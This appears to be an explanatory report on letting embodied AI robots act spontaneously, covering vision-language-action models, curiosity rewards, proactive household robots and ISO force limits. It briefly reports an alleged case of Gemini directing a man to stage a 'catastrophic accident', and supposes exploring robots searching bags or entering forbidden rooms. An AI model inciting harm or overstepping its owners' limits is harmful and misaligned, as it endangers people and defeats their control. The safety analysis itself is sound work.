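# Letting AI Systems Act Spontaneously in the Physical World: Harmless Bodies, Test Settings and the Ethics of Robot Experiments

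## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

Robots that run on large AI models can now do a fair number of household and factory tasks when people ask them to. Some researchers want robots that work out for themselves what to do. One proposal for studying such robots safely is to give them bodies too weak to hurt anyone and let them act freely only inside closed test settings.

In a hypothetical case, a household robot is standing in a living room and nobody has spoken to it since the morning. Its cameras detect a jacket on the floor, two mugs on a side table and papers spread over the sofa. Its software selects what to do, and the robot hangs up the jacket, carries the mugs to the kitchen and stacks the papers on a shelf. The owner comes home to a tidy room, but she had laid the papers out in a particular order before the robot stacked them.

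This robot is an embodied AI, meaning an AI that senses the physical world and acts on it through a body such as a robot, drone or vehicle. It has autonomy, the ability to choose and carry out actions without continuous human direction, since nobody steered its hand towards the mugs. The tidying was also a spontaneous action, meaning one that the system started or chose itself without being asked. An action can be autonomous without being spontaneous. If the owner had said "tidy the room" and gone out, the robot would have needed just as much autonomy, but she would have requested the tidying. A requested task can also include spontaneous actions, such as throwing the papers away when she asked only for a tidy room.

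In this report, "choose" and "decide" mean only that the software selected one of the actions available to it. The words imply nothing about wishes, consciousness or the cause of the selection. The cause might be a badly worded instruction or intrinsic motivation, which is a reward that the system computes for itself, for example for learning something new, without a task set from outside.

### How a model moves a robot

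Many of today's general-purpose robots run on a vision-language-action model. *HAF-VLA* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, describes the aim of these large trained models as mapping images and instructions directly to actions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, explains the process with RT-2, the Google model that gave the category its name in 2023. The model receives the current camera image and a question, such as what the robot should do to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. It returns a string of numbers that set the gripper's position, its angle and how far it opens. The arm moves a few inches, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats, perhaps dozens of times for one task. To teach the model these numbers, Google's workers spent 17 months steering 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 attempts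 at everyday tasks. The model's knowledge of Taylor Swift came from the internet material on which Google had trained the underlying model, since the robot data contained nothing about her.

Humanoids need a further layer because they can fall over. *CLIFT* (2026) describes a set-up for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in which the model outputs target angles for the arms and hands, plus a walking velocity and a heading, for the next 1.6 seconds. A separate controller turns these targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot upright. The model computes new targets only after the robot has carried out the old ones. Engineers can put a safety filter between the model and the motors, which is a separate check that blocks or changes a command before the motors carry it out.

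A model of this kind takes an instruction as one of its inputs, so it would not start tidying an empty living room on its own. Another part of the system has to supply the instruction, and this could be a second model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a product page, describes an "embodied reasoning" model that makes multi-step plans, which the action model then carries out. A person normally sets the planner's goal. Roughly, a robot acts spontaneously when no person sets that goal.

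### What robots could do in November 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The most concrete test took place on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2 humanoids from the robot maker Apptronik picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports a 96% success rate and describes the project as a proof of concept. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), adds that the company did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials the robots ran or how fast the line moved. The number of trials matters because 24 successes in 25 attempts and 2,400 in 2,500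 both come to 96%, but the larger sample would give a factory manager much stronger evidence that the robots are reliable.

Two weeks later, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It put general-purpose language models, the kind people use for writing and coding, in control of a simulated Unitree G1. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded in every scored run at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. All the models did badly at housework. In 90 attempts across all the models, five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack,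 and no model ended a run with any laundry in the washing machine.

The robot in the living room still does the very chores it would pick better than the best general-purpose models can, but it may not stay ahead for long. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported that Gemini Robotics 2, the previous version of Google's model, could direct a humanoid to cross a room and tidy up, though slowly and clumsily. Anthropic found in earlier tests that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and did much better when they supervised a controller that was already trained. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, keeps an index of their relative capability. Its *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) shows a more than ninefold rise in the three months to late November, compared with a 2.4-fold rise in the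 twelve months before. Language models now hold the top two places in that index, ahead of every architecture built specially for robots, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

People set the tasks in all of these tests, so none of the figures measures spontaneous action, but they do show how quickly robots are becoming less clumsy. A robot may be harmless at the moment partly because it is clumsy. Since that clumsiness is disappearing too fast to base a safety case on, the robot's body has to be weak.

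### Why anyone wants machines that act unasked

The most practical reason to let robots act spontaneously is that teaching them takes so much work. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says that in the usual method, a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and engineers train a model on the recordings. A robot that tries things out unprompted would produce its own data, mistakes included. A related reason is that every home is different and a robot has to adapt, because an owner who must specify every action saves little work.

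A more ambitious idea behind these is the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that human-like intelligence depends on having a body and using it. Josh Bongard, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont, told the futures magazine FARSIGHT that an agent must be able to push against the world and have the world push back, and that otherwise an AI cannot understand cause and effect very well. In the same article, Andrew Philippides, a professor of biorobotics at the University of Sussex, points out that animals move in order to perceive better, so sensing and acting are hard to separate. The November results are some evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, since general-purpose language models controlled an unfamiliar body tolerably after five practice runs per task. But the models failed to handle a pile of laundry, as a believer in embodiment would expect with soft, shifting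 objects.

Bongard also concludes that "without embodiment, AI is unsafe". In his view, a machine with no sense that it might itself be at risk is dangerous. *Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers a broader version of this argument as a thought experiment. A body limits experience to what its senses can take in, and a thought can take effect only through muscle and against inertia. The essay therefore suggests that designers treat embodiment as a deliberate constraint that keeps an intelligence local and its power to act manageable.

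This argument has some force for an animal, whose brain can act only through its body, but robots are often built differently. Lee recounts that RT-2 was too large to fit on its robot, so Google ran it in a data centre and sent the commands over a network. The arm's physical limits therefore did not apply to the model. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, predicts that AI agents may soon be able to operate any robot connected to the internet, though delay and unreliability are still obstacles. A program that can switch between bodies is not confined by any one of them. Bongard's sense of fragility might well teach a robot to avoid collisions, but not to leave the owner's papers alone.

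The opposing worry is that a body makes a dangerous AI more dangerous. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2026, calls embodiment a risk amplifier. An AI system without a body has to get a human to carry out a physical harm, and humans can refuse or lose interest. The white paper cites a case now in litigation, in which Google's Gemini allegedly gave a man the address of a storage unit at Miami airport and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" there. He got tired of waiting for the truck he was supposed to destroy and went home. With a capable robot, an AI system would no longer need a human to act for it. The institute concedes that for today's systems, persuading people would be easier than doing such things by robot, but it expects this to change.

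The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two sides make different comparisons. The LessWrong essay compares an intelligence tied to one body with one spread across networks, while the institute compares an AI system with the same system plus a robot. Present-day robotics mostly adds a body to software that keeps all its other connections, so the software gains abilities and loses none. The institute is therefore right about robots as companies now build them.

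### The proposal in four premises

If a body adds risk, the natural response is to make it a body that cannot do much. Set out step by step, the proposal runs:

1. Harm needs physical means. An AI system can hurt someone only if it can bring force, or some other physical effect, to bear on them.
2. A weak body lacks those means. Designers can build a harmless body, that is, a robot body whose mass, speed, force or softness is meant to keep it from injuring anyone.
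3. A closed setting holds no victims. If the robot acts only where there is nobody to hurt, it hurts nobody.
4. What is learned there carries over. The way the system behaves in the test is a guide to the way it will behave in the world.

Researchers can therefore let the system act spontaneously without putting anyone at risk, and a good record will show that the system is fit to leave the test setting.

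Various people have argued for parts of this proposal without endorsing all of it. The institute's point about needing a human to carry out the act lends some support to premise 1, but the Miami case exposes a weakness in the premise, since a system can act physically by persuading a person to act for it. The LessWrong essay makes a claim similar to premise 2, but it expects any body to restrain an AI, whereas the proposal requires a weak one. FARSIGHT comes close to premises 3 and 4. It calls letting an embodied AI loose on the real world "likely a risky idea" and favours training a virtual body in a simulated world, which can also run much faster than reality. The article reports the standard objection that even a bouncing ball is very hard to simulate, and that people, with their varying intentions, are harder still. Roboticists use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the resulting difference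 between how a robot behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the world.

The premises support two separate claims. Premises 1 to 3 support the containment claim, that nobody is harmed during the test beyond the risks they agreed to. An engineer who works beside a prototype may have accepted the chance of a bruise, but a bystander, a person affected by a robot trial who did not sign up for it, has accepted no risk. Premise 4 supports only the evidence claim, that good behaviour in the test shows the system will behave well outside it.

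Either claim can hold without the other. In Artificial Analysis' test, a model that dropped a simulated dish broke nothing and endangered nobody, so containment was close to perfect. But how the same model would control a real G1 in a real kitchen is an open question. The Mercedes trial, by contrast, took place on a production line in use, which is about the best place to find out how a robot performs there. That setting does nothing by itself to keep people safe, so the engineers have to protect them by other means.

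The two claims are also in tension, because much of what makes the test safer also removes something the researchers need to see. They cannot learn what a robot would do with a full saucepan if it is too weak to lift one, or how it would behave around a small child if the room has no people in it. Moving the model to a different body later makes the problem worse. Google DeepMind advertises that its models can adapt to any two-armed robot in a few hours, so a model that caused no harm with soft, slow arms could be controlling strong ones the same day. The Physical AI Safety Institute says its main concern is models that do very well in evaluations and then cause unexpected harm in use. Containing such a model throughout testing would not prevent that later harm.

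A robot that tidies unasked is also an experimental technology, meaning there is too little operating experience with it to know its risks and benefits in advance. At some point, that experience has to come from homes with people in them.

### Three things called a sandbox

Developers and officials often describe a closed or supervised trial as a "sandbox", and the word covers arrangements with little in common.

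A test enclosure is a real space where people try out a robot behind barriers, with stop controls and limits on its network connection. Google collected much of RT-2's training data in three purpose-built test kitchens, and a kitchen like that becomes an enclosure once it has those safeguards. Because objects in an enclosure really move and break, tests there can produce evidence about friction, weight and wear. Containment depends on how well the barriers work.

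A simulator is software that stands in for the physical world. No real object moves, so the simulated body cannot injure anyone, however strong it is in the simulation. Evidence from a simulator applies to a robot only if it holds despite the differences between the simulation and the physical world, which are called the sim-to-real gap.

A regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme for supervised trials that sets who may test what, and under which conditions. It is not itself a physical barrier, and the trial may take place on a public pavement. A company that reports a safe year "in a sandbox" could therefore mean that its robot was kept behind a fence, existed only as software, or operated under a permit among bystanders.

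## How robots come to act without being told

When no person sets a robot's goal, its software has to. Engineers have built this in three main ways. They reward the robot for learning, let it make up goals and practise them, or have it predict what a person will need and act before the person does. A robot that predicts people's needs at least takes account of somebody's wishes, though it may misjudge them, while a robot rewarded for learning does so only if a designer builds that in.

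### Rewarding a robot for learning

The simplest way to make a robot explore is to reward it for surprise. The software predicts what the robot's sensors will register after each possible action, then selects the action for which it expects the largest error. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) explains that this goes wrong in uncontrolled surroundings because some things stay unpredictable however long a robot studies them. The robot might repeatedly run fast into a wall because it cannot predict exactly how it will bounce. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) gives the gentler example of a television showing static, which the robot would watch for hours.

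Their solution is to reward the recent fall in prediction error, which they call learning progress. After each action, the software squares the difference between the predicted and the actual sensor readings and stores the result. It then compares two averages:

learning progress = earlier average error − recent average error

In the 2007 version, each average typically covers about 25 errors, and the two averages lie 15 errors apart. The errors in both averages have to come from similar situations. Otherwise a robot in front of the static could earn a reward by closing its eyes, since a black picture is easy to predict. The software therefore sorts the robot's experiences into regions and keeps a separate list of errors for each one. It starts with a single region and splits any region that holds too many examples (more than 50 in the 2004 experiment) in two.

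Suppose that a household robot has four things to explore, with these made-up errors:

| Object | Earlier error | Recent error | Reward for surprise | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Random noise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ball | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fragile vase | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A robot rewarded for surprise goes to the noise and stays there. If it is rewarded for learning progress instead, it ignores the wall, which it already predicts almost perfectly, and the noise, which it will never predict any better. It picks the vase, because its predictions are improving fastest there. The reward doesn't take into account what the vase is worth or that the owner cannot replace it.

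A designer could add a penalty for touching the vase. Oudeyer and colleagues note that a weighted sum can combine learning progress with other rewards, and in this example any penalty above 0.1 would send the robot to the ball. But the designer would have to think of vases before the robot encountered one. The 2004 software also typically chose one action in five at random. A penalty has no effect on those choices, so a safety filter has to block any action that must never happen.

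### The robot on the playmat

In the 2004 experiment, the researchers tested learning progress on a real robot, Sony's robot dog AIBO. They put it on a baby's playmat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The AIBO could turn its head, bash with a leg and crouch to bite. About once a second, its software chose the direction, strength or depth of the next movement. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether a toy was in view, whether something was in the robot's mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. At the start, the software had no information about how the movements affected the sensors.

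In a typical run, the AIBO moved at random for a short time and then mostly looked around. After that it bit and bashed a great deal, usually at empty air. Later it turned towards the toys but confused which to bite and which to bash. In the end it often bit the toy for biting and bashed the toy for bashing. At times these actions were 30 times as common as under random choice, although nobody had programmed either task. Other runs were similar, with some stages swapped or added. The researchers had not yet done statistics on the runs, so the order of the stages was only a pattern they had noticed in several of them.

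The playmat experiment was an early case of a small robot acting spontaneously in a setting people had prepared for it. The researchers had picked toys that could take rough treatment, but the same reward would have applied to a vase left on the mat. The setting was also not sealed, because the sensor for swinging objects could register people walking past.

More recent work suggests that curiosity mainly saves time. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) compares three levels of curiosity: none, curiosity about vision, touch and body position, and curiosity about everything the robot sensed, including a voice that gave feedback. The robot learned fastest with the most curiosity. With none, it eventually handled new sentences about as well, but took much longer to learn. A developer could therefore leave curiosity out and accept slower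 training, which may be better when the robot would be exploring somebody's home.

### Goals that a robot sets for itself

A robot can also make up a goal, such as getting a cup onto a shelf, and practise until it succeeds. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) calls exploration "autotelic" when the learner generates its own goals. Roboticists call it open-ended learning when a robot keeps acquiring skills without a fixed list of tasks.

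In *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) describe one way to define success for such a robot. It first explores with no assigned task. People then give it tasks it did not know about while exploring, and its score is its average performance across them. The best preparation for unknown tasks is to try almost everything, including things nobody would ever ask for. A household robot might learn something each time it searched a visitor's bag, broke a glass, since each one shatters differently, or entered a room the family had forbidden.

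Baldassarre and colleagues call the general difficulty the autonomy-alignment problem. People want the robot to learn things that are useful to them and to respect their limits, but also to have enough freedom to discover skills they would not have thought of. The researchers compare this to a dilemma in machine learning, where a system must choose between an action that has worked before and an untried one that may work better. Here the robot has to make that choice about whole objectives. The researchers consider open-ended learning the hardest case, since robots that learn this way explore by design. Often the robot will only waste time, spending weeks on skills its owner has no use for.

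How much a robot explores also depends on what people want from it. For an ordinary task, the user is satisfied if the robot can reliably reach one successful state. If the task is to "learn to manipulate fruit", the user wants the robot to master as many results as possible, so that she can choose among them later. So a robot told to learn to handle glassware would probably break more glasses than one told to put a glass away, even if both understood their orders perfectly.

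### The Purpose framework

To remedy this, Baldassarre and colleagues propose giving robots purposes. A purpose is what people want the robot to do, learn or avoid, described in terms that apply anywhere. The robot works out what it means in a particular place.

The framework has three levels. At the human level, a purpose leads to different goals in different places. Sorting fruit into containers, for example, might mean putting bananas in a basket in one shop and pears on a plate in another. At the robot level, the robot likewise holds its own version of the purpose and derives local goals from it. A purpose that designers built in, such as keeping the battery charged, is called a "need", and one that the robot learned is called a "mission". The last level is the physical world, including the robot's own body. The human and the robot are aligned when their goals correspond to the same states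 of that world.

In the formal version, each purpose has a utility function, which gives a positive number to outcomes that people want and a negative number to outcomes they want to avoid. Each purpose also has a priority, written π. If the robot can pursue several purposes at once, it adds them up:

total utility = π₁U₁ + π₂U₂ + …

Keeping the two numbers apart lets a user make a purpose more or less important without changing which outcomes count as good.

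A hypothetical robot illustrates the method. It has a charging need with priority 2 and a mission, with priority 10, to be near a smiling person during the day. It visits the person so persistently that its battery may run out, and one night it disturbs somebody who is asleep. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives a negative utility to approaching people at night. From then on, the robot recharges when it needs to and keeps away from sleeping people. However, the user discovered the missing rule only because the robot had already disturbed someone, and she would have discovered a missing rule about vases only after the robot had broken one.

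Priorities can also be too weak to enforce a prohibition. When two purposes conflict, the framework allows the robot to choose between them at random, with better odds for the purpose whose priority times utility is higher. Suppose that protecting objects has priority 5 and exploring has priority 2, that both have a utility of 1, and that the formula's remaining parameter, which sets how strongly the odds favour the higher score, is also 1. The robot then protects the object with a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + e²), or about 95%, and explores about one time in twenty. For anything a robot must never do, it is better to use a strict ranking, which the framework also allows and in which the robot must satisfy a safety purpose before it pursues any other.

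Getting the robot's missions right is a harder problem. The formalisation defines a mission using a function that translates the robot's representation of an outcome into the person's. Anyone with a reliable function of this kind would already have solved much of the alignment problem. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that people could describe the mission in words or that the robot could generalise from outcomes they approve of. They acknowledge that words are ambiguous, that a robot sees only a limited number of examples and that feedback takes people's time. They offer possible strategies, but no tested solution, for weighing purposes against each other, turning an abstract purpose into goals for a particular room and learning the skills to reach them. Their contribution is theoretical, and they leave building robots based on it to later work.

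The formalisation also deals only with end states, a simplification the researchers acknowledge. This is a serious limit for a robot that explores a home. The robot could search the visitor's bag and put everything back, or enter a forbidden room and leave again, and the end state would be the same as if it had done neither. To rule out such behaviour, a purpose would have to cover what the robot does along the way.

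### Household robots that act first

A household robot can also take its goals from a person's habits. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026), a model watches someone at a desk and writes rules for a robot that each link a visible event to one action. The robot can pick up an object and put it next to the person, in a storage area or in the trash can. This short list of actions makes the robot easier to predict, but the owner may be unable to recover a letter it throws away.

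*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) sorts robot help by how much the robot has to infer. In reactive help, the person's goal and next steps are both known. In collaborative help, the goal is known, but the robot has to infer the next steps. In "unprompted" help, nobody gives the robot a goal, so it has to infer one from past behaviour and the state of the home. The robot that tidied the living room was giving this last kind of help, the only kind that fully frees the owner from delegating.

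Researchers had usually tested such robots against recordings of human behaviour, and a recording cannot react to a robot's mistake. Patel and Chernova instead put the software in a simulated home with a simulated person. The daily routines came from a dataset covering three simulated households over several weeks. In one version, the language model GPT-4o mini played the person. When the robot moved an object, the person could accept the move, undo it or carry the object to where she needed it. In the other, the person followed a script and fetched objects from wherever the robot had left them. The software watched for five days before it began to act, and it retrained every five days.

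Two earlier methods scored much lower with the responsive person than against recordings. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong moves and missed chances to help, STREAK fell from 0.677 to 0.002 and SLaTe-PRO from 0.634 to 0.216.

Errors can build on each other, because every misplaced object makes the home less like the one in the training data. Patel and Chernova prove a bound on how long a collapse takes under a simple model. Suppose a robot gets 10% of its steps wrong at first, and each mistake raises this rate by one percentage point. After 90 mistakes it gets every step wrong, and by their formula there is at least a 95% chance that it reaches that point within about 1,350 steps. The model assumes that nothing lowers the error rate, but in a real home the owner's corrections might.

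### What an unwanted action costs

Patel and Chernova count unwanted actions by comparing each day with the moves the person would have made without a robot. If the robot has already made a move correctly, the person skips it. If the robot has put the object in the wrong place, the person has to make a corrected move from there. The person may also undo something the robot did, which adds a move. The net saving is the number of skipped moves minus the number of undone ones. Patel and Chernova report corrected moves separately because the extra time they take varies so much. A misplaced bowl might take a second to reach or several minutes to find.

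The paper's own method, GAP, uses a language model to group a person's past movements into goals such as making breakfast. It learns the usual order and timing of the steps, estimates what the person is doing now and will do next, and moves objects accordingly. If the person rejects a placement, GAP becomes less likely to repeat it that day. The figures below are per 100 moves that the person would have made without help. "Perfect foresight" is a comparison program that is given the person's future moves.

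| Software | Net moves saved, responsive person | Moves corrected, responsive person | Net moves saved, scripted person | Moves corrected, scripted person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 17.7 | 11.7 | 30.8 | 10.1 |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| STREAK | −159.9 | 10.6 | 20.3 | 48.3 |
| Plain language model | −174.5 | 62.1 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| Perfect foresight | 44.4 | 8.2 | 51.3 | 8.8 |

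With STREAK in the house, the responsive person made about 260 moves where she would otherwise have made 100, even though the researchers had limited the robot to two actions per time step. The plain language model did even worse, but it was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so its failure is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

GAP was clearly the best of the realistic methods, but it is worth having only if corrections take little extra effort. With the responsive person, it saved 17.7 moves and caused 11.7 corrections, so the benefit disappears if each correction takes more extra effort than about one and a half ordinary moves. With the scripted person, the limit is about three moves. A few long searches for a cereal bowl would exceed either limit.

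The test probably misses some of the harm from unwanted actions. The responsive person is instructed to save effort and to undo a move mainly when leaving the object there would do harm, as with raw steak in a cabinet. If she dislikes a move but puts up with it, it doesn't count against the robot unless she later needs the object. The owner who found her papers in a stack might have been annoyed but left them there, and the test would have recorded no problem. The robots in the test can also only move objects from one place to another, and undoing a move always counts the same, so the test doesn't measure damage such as a broken vase.

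The test also misses some benefits, because the simulated person's goals hardly change. Someone whose robot makes the toast might use the time to cook an omelette instead of scrambled eggs, but the test doesn't count the better breakfast as a benefit of the robot's help. Patel and Chernova say that studies with real users should check how well their simulated person represents them.

GAP also needs to make some mistakes in order to learn. In one comparison with the scripted person, the software only watched until the last five days. It then saved more moves than usual, 36.1 per 100 instead of 30.8, but caused 16.0 corrections instead of 10.1. In the usual runs, acting earlier had apparently taught it which moves to avoid, so there is reason to let a robot of this kind keep learning after any test. GAP also adjusts how far ahead it acts, with a target of about one reversed placement in three.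 That rate may be acceptable for cereal bowls, but it would be too high for fragile objects such as vases.

### When asking first is better

A robot could avoid many of these mistakes by asking, but if it asks about everything, the owner again has to make every decision herself. Patel and Chernova list answering a robot's questions as one of the burdens it imposes, along with supervising it when she does not trust it.

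A rough rule can help a robot decide whether to ask before acting. Let p be the probability that the person wants the action, w the harm to her if she does not, and q the inconvenience of the question, including any delay. If her answer is reliable, asking is better than acting without asking when (1 − p) × w is greater than q.

With the responsive person, GAP's moves were right 62% of the time when they served a goal she was already pursuing, and 53% of the time when they prepared for a later one. Suppose that a question is half as much trouble to her as a move. If she has to make one move to put back milk that the robot fetched at the wrong moment, the expected trouble from fetching it is 0.38 moves for a current goal and 0.47 for a later one. Both are below 0.5, so the robot should go ahead, though only just for the later goal. Throwing away a letter she needs might be as much trouble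 to her as 100 moves. Even if the robot is 99% sure she wants it gone, the expected trouble is one move, so it should ask.

However, the robot has to know w. A reward for learning progress doesn't include it, and Patel and Chernova treat nearly all actions as equally costly. They say robots still need to be able to distinguish reversible from irreversible actions. For now, a cruder rule seems safer, in which designers list the actions that a person can easily reverse and the robot asks before doing anything else.

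An exception is an emergency, when delay may cause harm. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that interact with people, includes a scene in which someone is at risk of falling. The correct response is to alert the caregiver at once, without waiting for a request, because a needless warning does little harm and a late one might be useless. In less urgent scenes, the robot should ask a brief question if it is unclear what a person needs, and stay available without interrupting if there is little sign that anyone wants help. When a person declines an offer, the robot has to stop offering.

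The owner of the living room was out, and a message about two mugs would have been a nuisance. The robot could reasonably have carried them to the kitchen and hung up the jacket, since she could reverse either in seconds. But the order of her papers existed only in how she had laid them out, and stacking them destroyed it. The robot should have messaged her about the papers or left them on the sofa until she came home.

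## Limiting the force a robot's body can apply

A limit on the force a robot's body can apply doesn't depend on the robot's judgement, whereas a rule to ask before doing anything irreversible works only if the robot recognises which actions are irreversible. An arm too light and slow to bruise anyone still can't bruise anyone if the robot misreads an instruction, explores out of curiosity or is hacked. Engineers can calculate how hard the body can hit, even though nobody can list in advance everything a spontaneously acting robot will do.

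*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, calls a robot's physical layer the last line of defence against physical harm. It points out that safety checks built for chatbots examine text, and that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. It argues for hardware limits as well as better-behaved software, since neither covers every danger.

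### Ways to make a body harmless

The simplest measure is to make the moving parts light, so there is less mass behind a blow. Makers of collaborative robots (arms meant to work beside people without a cage) use light links and rounded edges, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of safety limits for robots that touch people. Soft coverings spread a blow over more skin and make it last longer, which lowers the peak force.

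A compliant joint has a spring between the motor and the link. If the arm hits a person, the spring deflects, so the person does not feel the full inertia of the motor and its gears. But the spring also stores energy, and if it releases that energy suddenly, the arm can move faster than the motor alone could drive it.

Engineers can also limit torque, the turning force at each joint. A small motor can produce only a little torque, but a large one needs a controller to limit it. Sensing skin signals the controller when contact occurs. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes such a skin on Gene.01, an Italian humanoid. The skin detects force, pressure, temperature and nearby objects. Generative Bionics plans its first tests in a working shipyard in early 2027.

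Only some of these measures work regardless of what the software does. NIST, the US standards institute, describes "power and force limiting" as a function that stops the robot when a contact exceeds a limit. Both that function and a sensing skin need working sensors and code. Engineers can keep the code separate from the AI model, as they do with a safety filter, which makes it much harder for a bad decision by the model to defeat the protection. But if all the software fails, the only protection left is low mass, soft material and weak motors.

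A virtual energy tank is a software limit suited to robots that learn by trial and error. The controller starts with a fixed budget of energy, and every movement draws on it. If engineers set the budget below the energy that would hurt a person, the robot cannot put that much energy into a blow. Zanella and colleagues cite work in which a robot learned under such a budget, which can apply both during and after learning. They warn that a budget set too high restricts nothing in practice. They also warn that even a small amount of energy can cause a dangerous jerk if the robot releases it all at once, so the controller also has to limit power.

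### How fast an arm may hit someone

The usual calculation comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. In 2025 ISO copied the contact limits unchanged into an annex of ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots.

The model reduces a collision to two masses with a spring between them. The mass m_R is the part of the robot that contributes to the blow, and m_H is the part of the person that does. The spring, with stiffness k, stands for the body tissue at the point of contact. The robot arrives at speed v while the person stands still. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the person begins to move, until both have the same speed. At that instant the compression is greatest, and so is the force on the person. Because the collision conserves momentum,

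shared speed = m_R × v / (m_R + m_H)

The two masses moving together have less kinetic energy than the robot had on its own. The missing energy is in the spring:

energy in the spring = ½μv², with μ = 1/(1/m_H + 1/m_R)

Here μ is the effective mass of the collision as a whole. A spring under a force F stores F²/2k. If F_max is the largest force the person should feel, setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

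v = F_max/√(μk)

ISO/TS 15066 gives a force limit, a stiffness and a mass for each region of the body. For the chest, the mass is 40 kg, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre and the limit for a brief knock is 280 newtons (N), about the weight of a 29 kg object. The specification counts the robot's mass as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 10 kg. The reduced mass of the chest and robot, μ, is then 8 kg, and the speed limit is 280/√(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second, roughly half of walking pace. A knock at that speed puts about 1.6 joules into the chest, as much energy as a 1 kg bag of sugar has after falling 16 cm.

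A person with their back to a wall cannot recoil, so Zanella and colleagues recommend a stricter calculation for this case. It treats m_H as infinite and uses the force limit for sustained pressure, which is 140 N for the chest. The table gives the speed limits for both cases.

| Robot mass in the collision | Person free to recoil | Person against a wall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 1.28 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
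| 5 kg | 0.84 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 10 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| 20 kg | 0.48 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 35 kg | 0.41 m/s | 0.15 m/s |

Engineers want light arms because, as the table shows, cutting the mass from 10 kg to 2 kg lets the arm move about twice as fast for the same impact force. Padding also helps. A pad as stiff as the chest would halve the combined stiffness and raise the 10 kg arm's limit from 0.63 to about 0.89 metres per second, as long as the blow did not squash the pad flat.

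The formula uses the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other, so a limit on the robot's own speed does not account for a person running into it. The formula also treats the arm as a coasting mass, so it leaves out the force a motor adds if it keeps pushing after impact. This force is the greater danger when the person is against a wall. Engineers therefore have to limit the motors' force separately.

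The permissible force also depends on the contact area. According to DGUV (2019), the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, it rises in proportion to the area and then levels off at a fixed maximum. If the pressure limit is 200 N per square centimetre, an edge that touches half a square centimetre may press with only 100 N, and the 10 kg arm has to slow from 0.63 to 0.22 metres per second. The arm's weight has not changed, so whether a body is harmless depends partly on what it is holding. For this reason, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2 moved away from the idea of a collaborative robot, and engineers can now verify only an application as collaborative, meaning a particular robot doing a particular job.

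### How reliable the limits are

The force limits come mainly from a study at the University of Mainz. The researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. Because collisions are faster than this pressing, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice the force for contacts shorter than half a second, on the grounds that tissue tolerates brief loads better. For the chest, this raises the limit from 140 N to 280 N.

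Pain is a cautious criterion because it normally begins well before injury. Zanella and colleagues also explain that researchers have little choice, since most injury data come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, from which it is hard to tell where mild injury begins in a living person. But healthy adults are a narrow sample for a robot meant to explore a home. The study provides no measurements for toddlers or for frail older people whose skin tears easily.

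The other numbers in the formula are less certain. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, reports that the stiffness values used with the ISO/TS 15066 limits had never been verified experimentally, and it ran a follow-up study to determine new ones. It warns that combining new force limits with old stiffness values would give incorrect test results and could seriously endanger workers' health.

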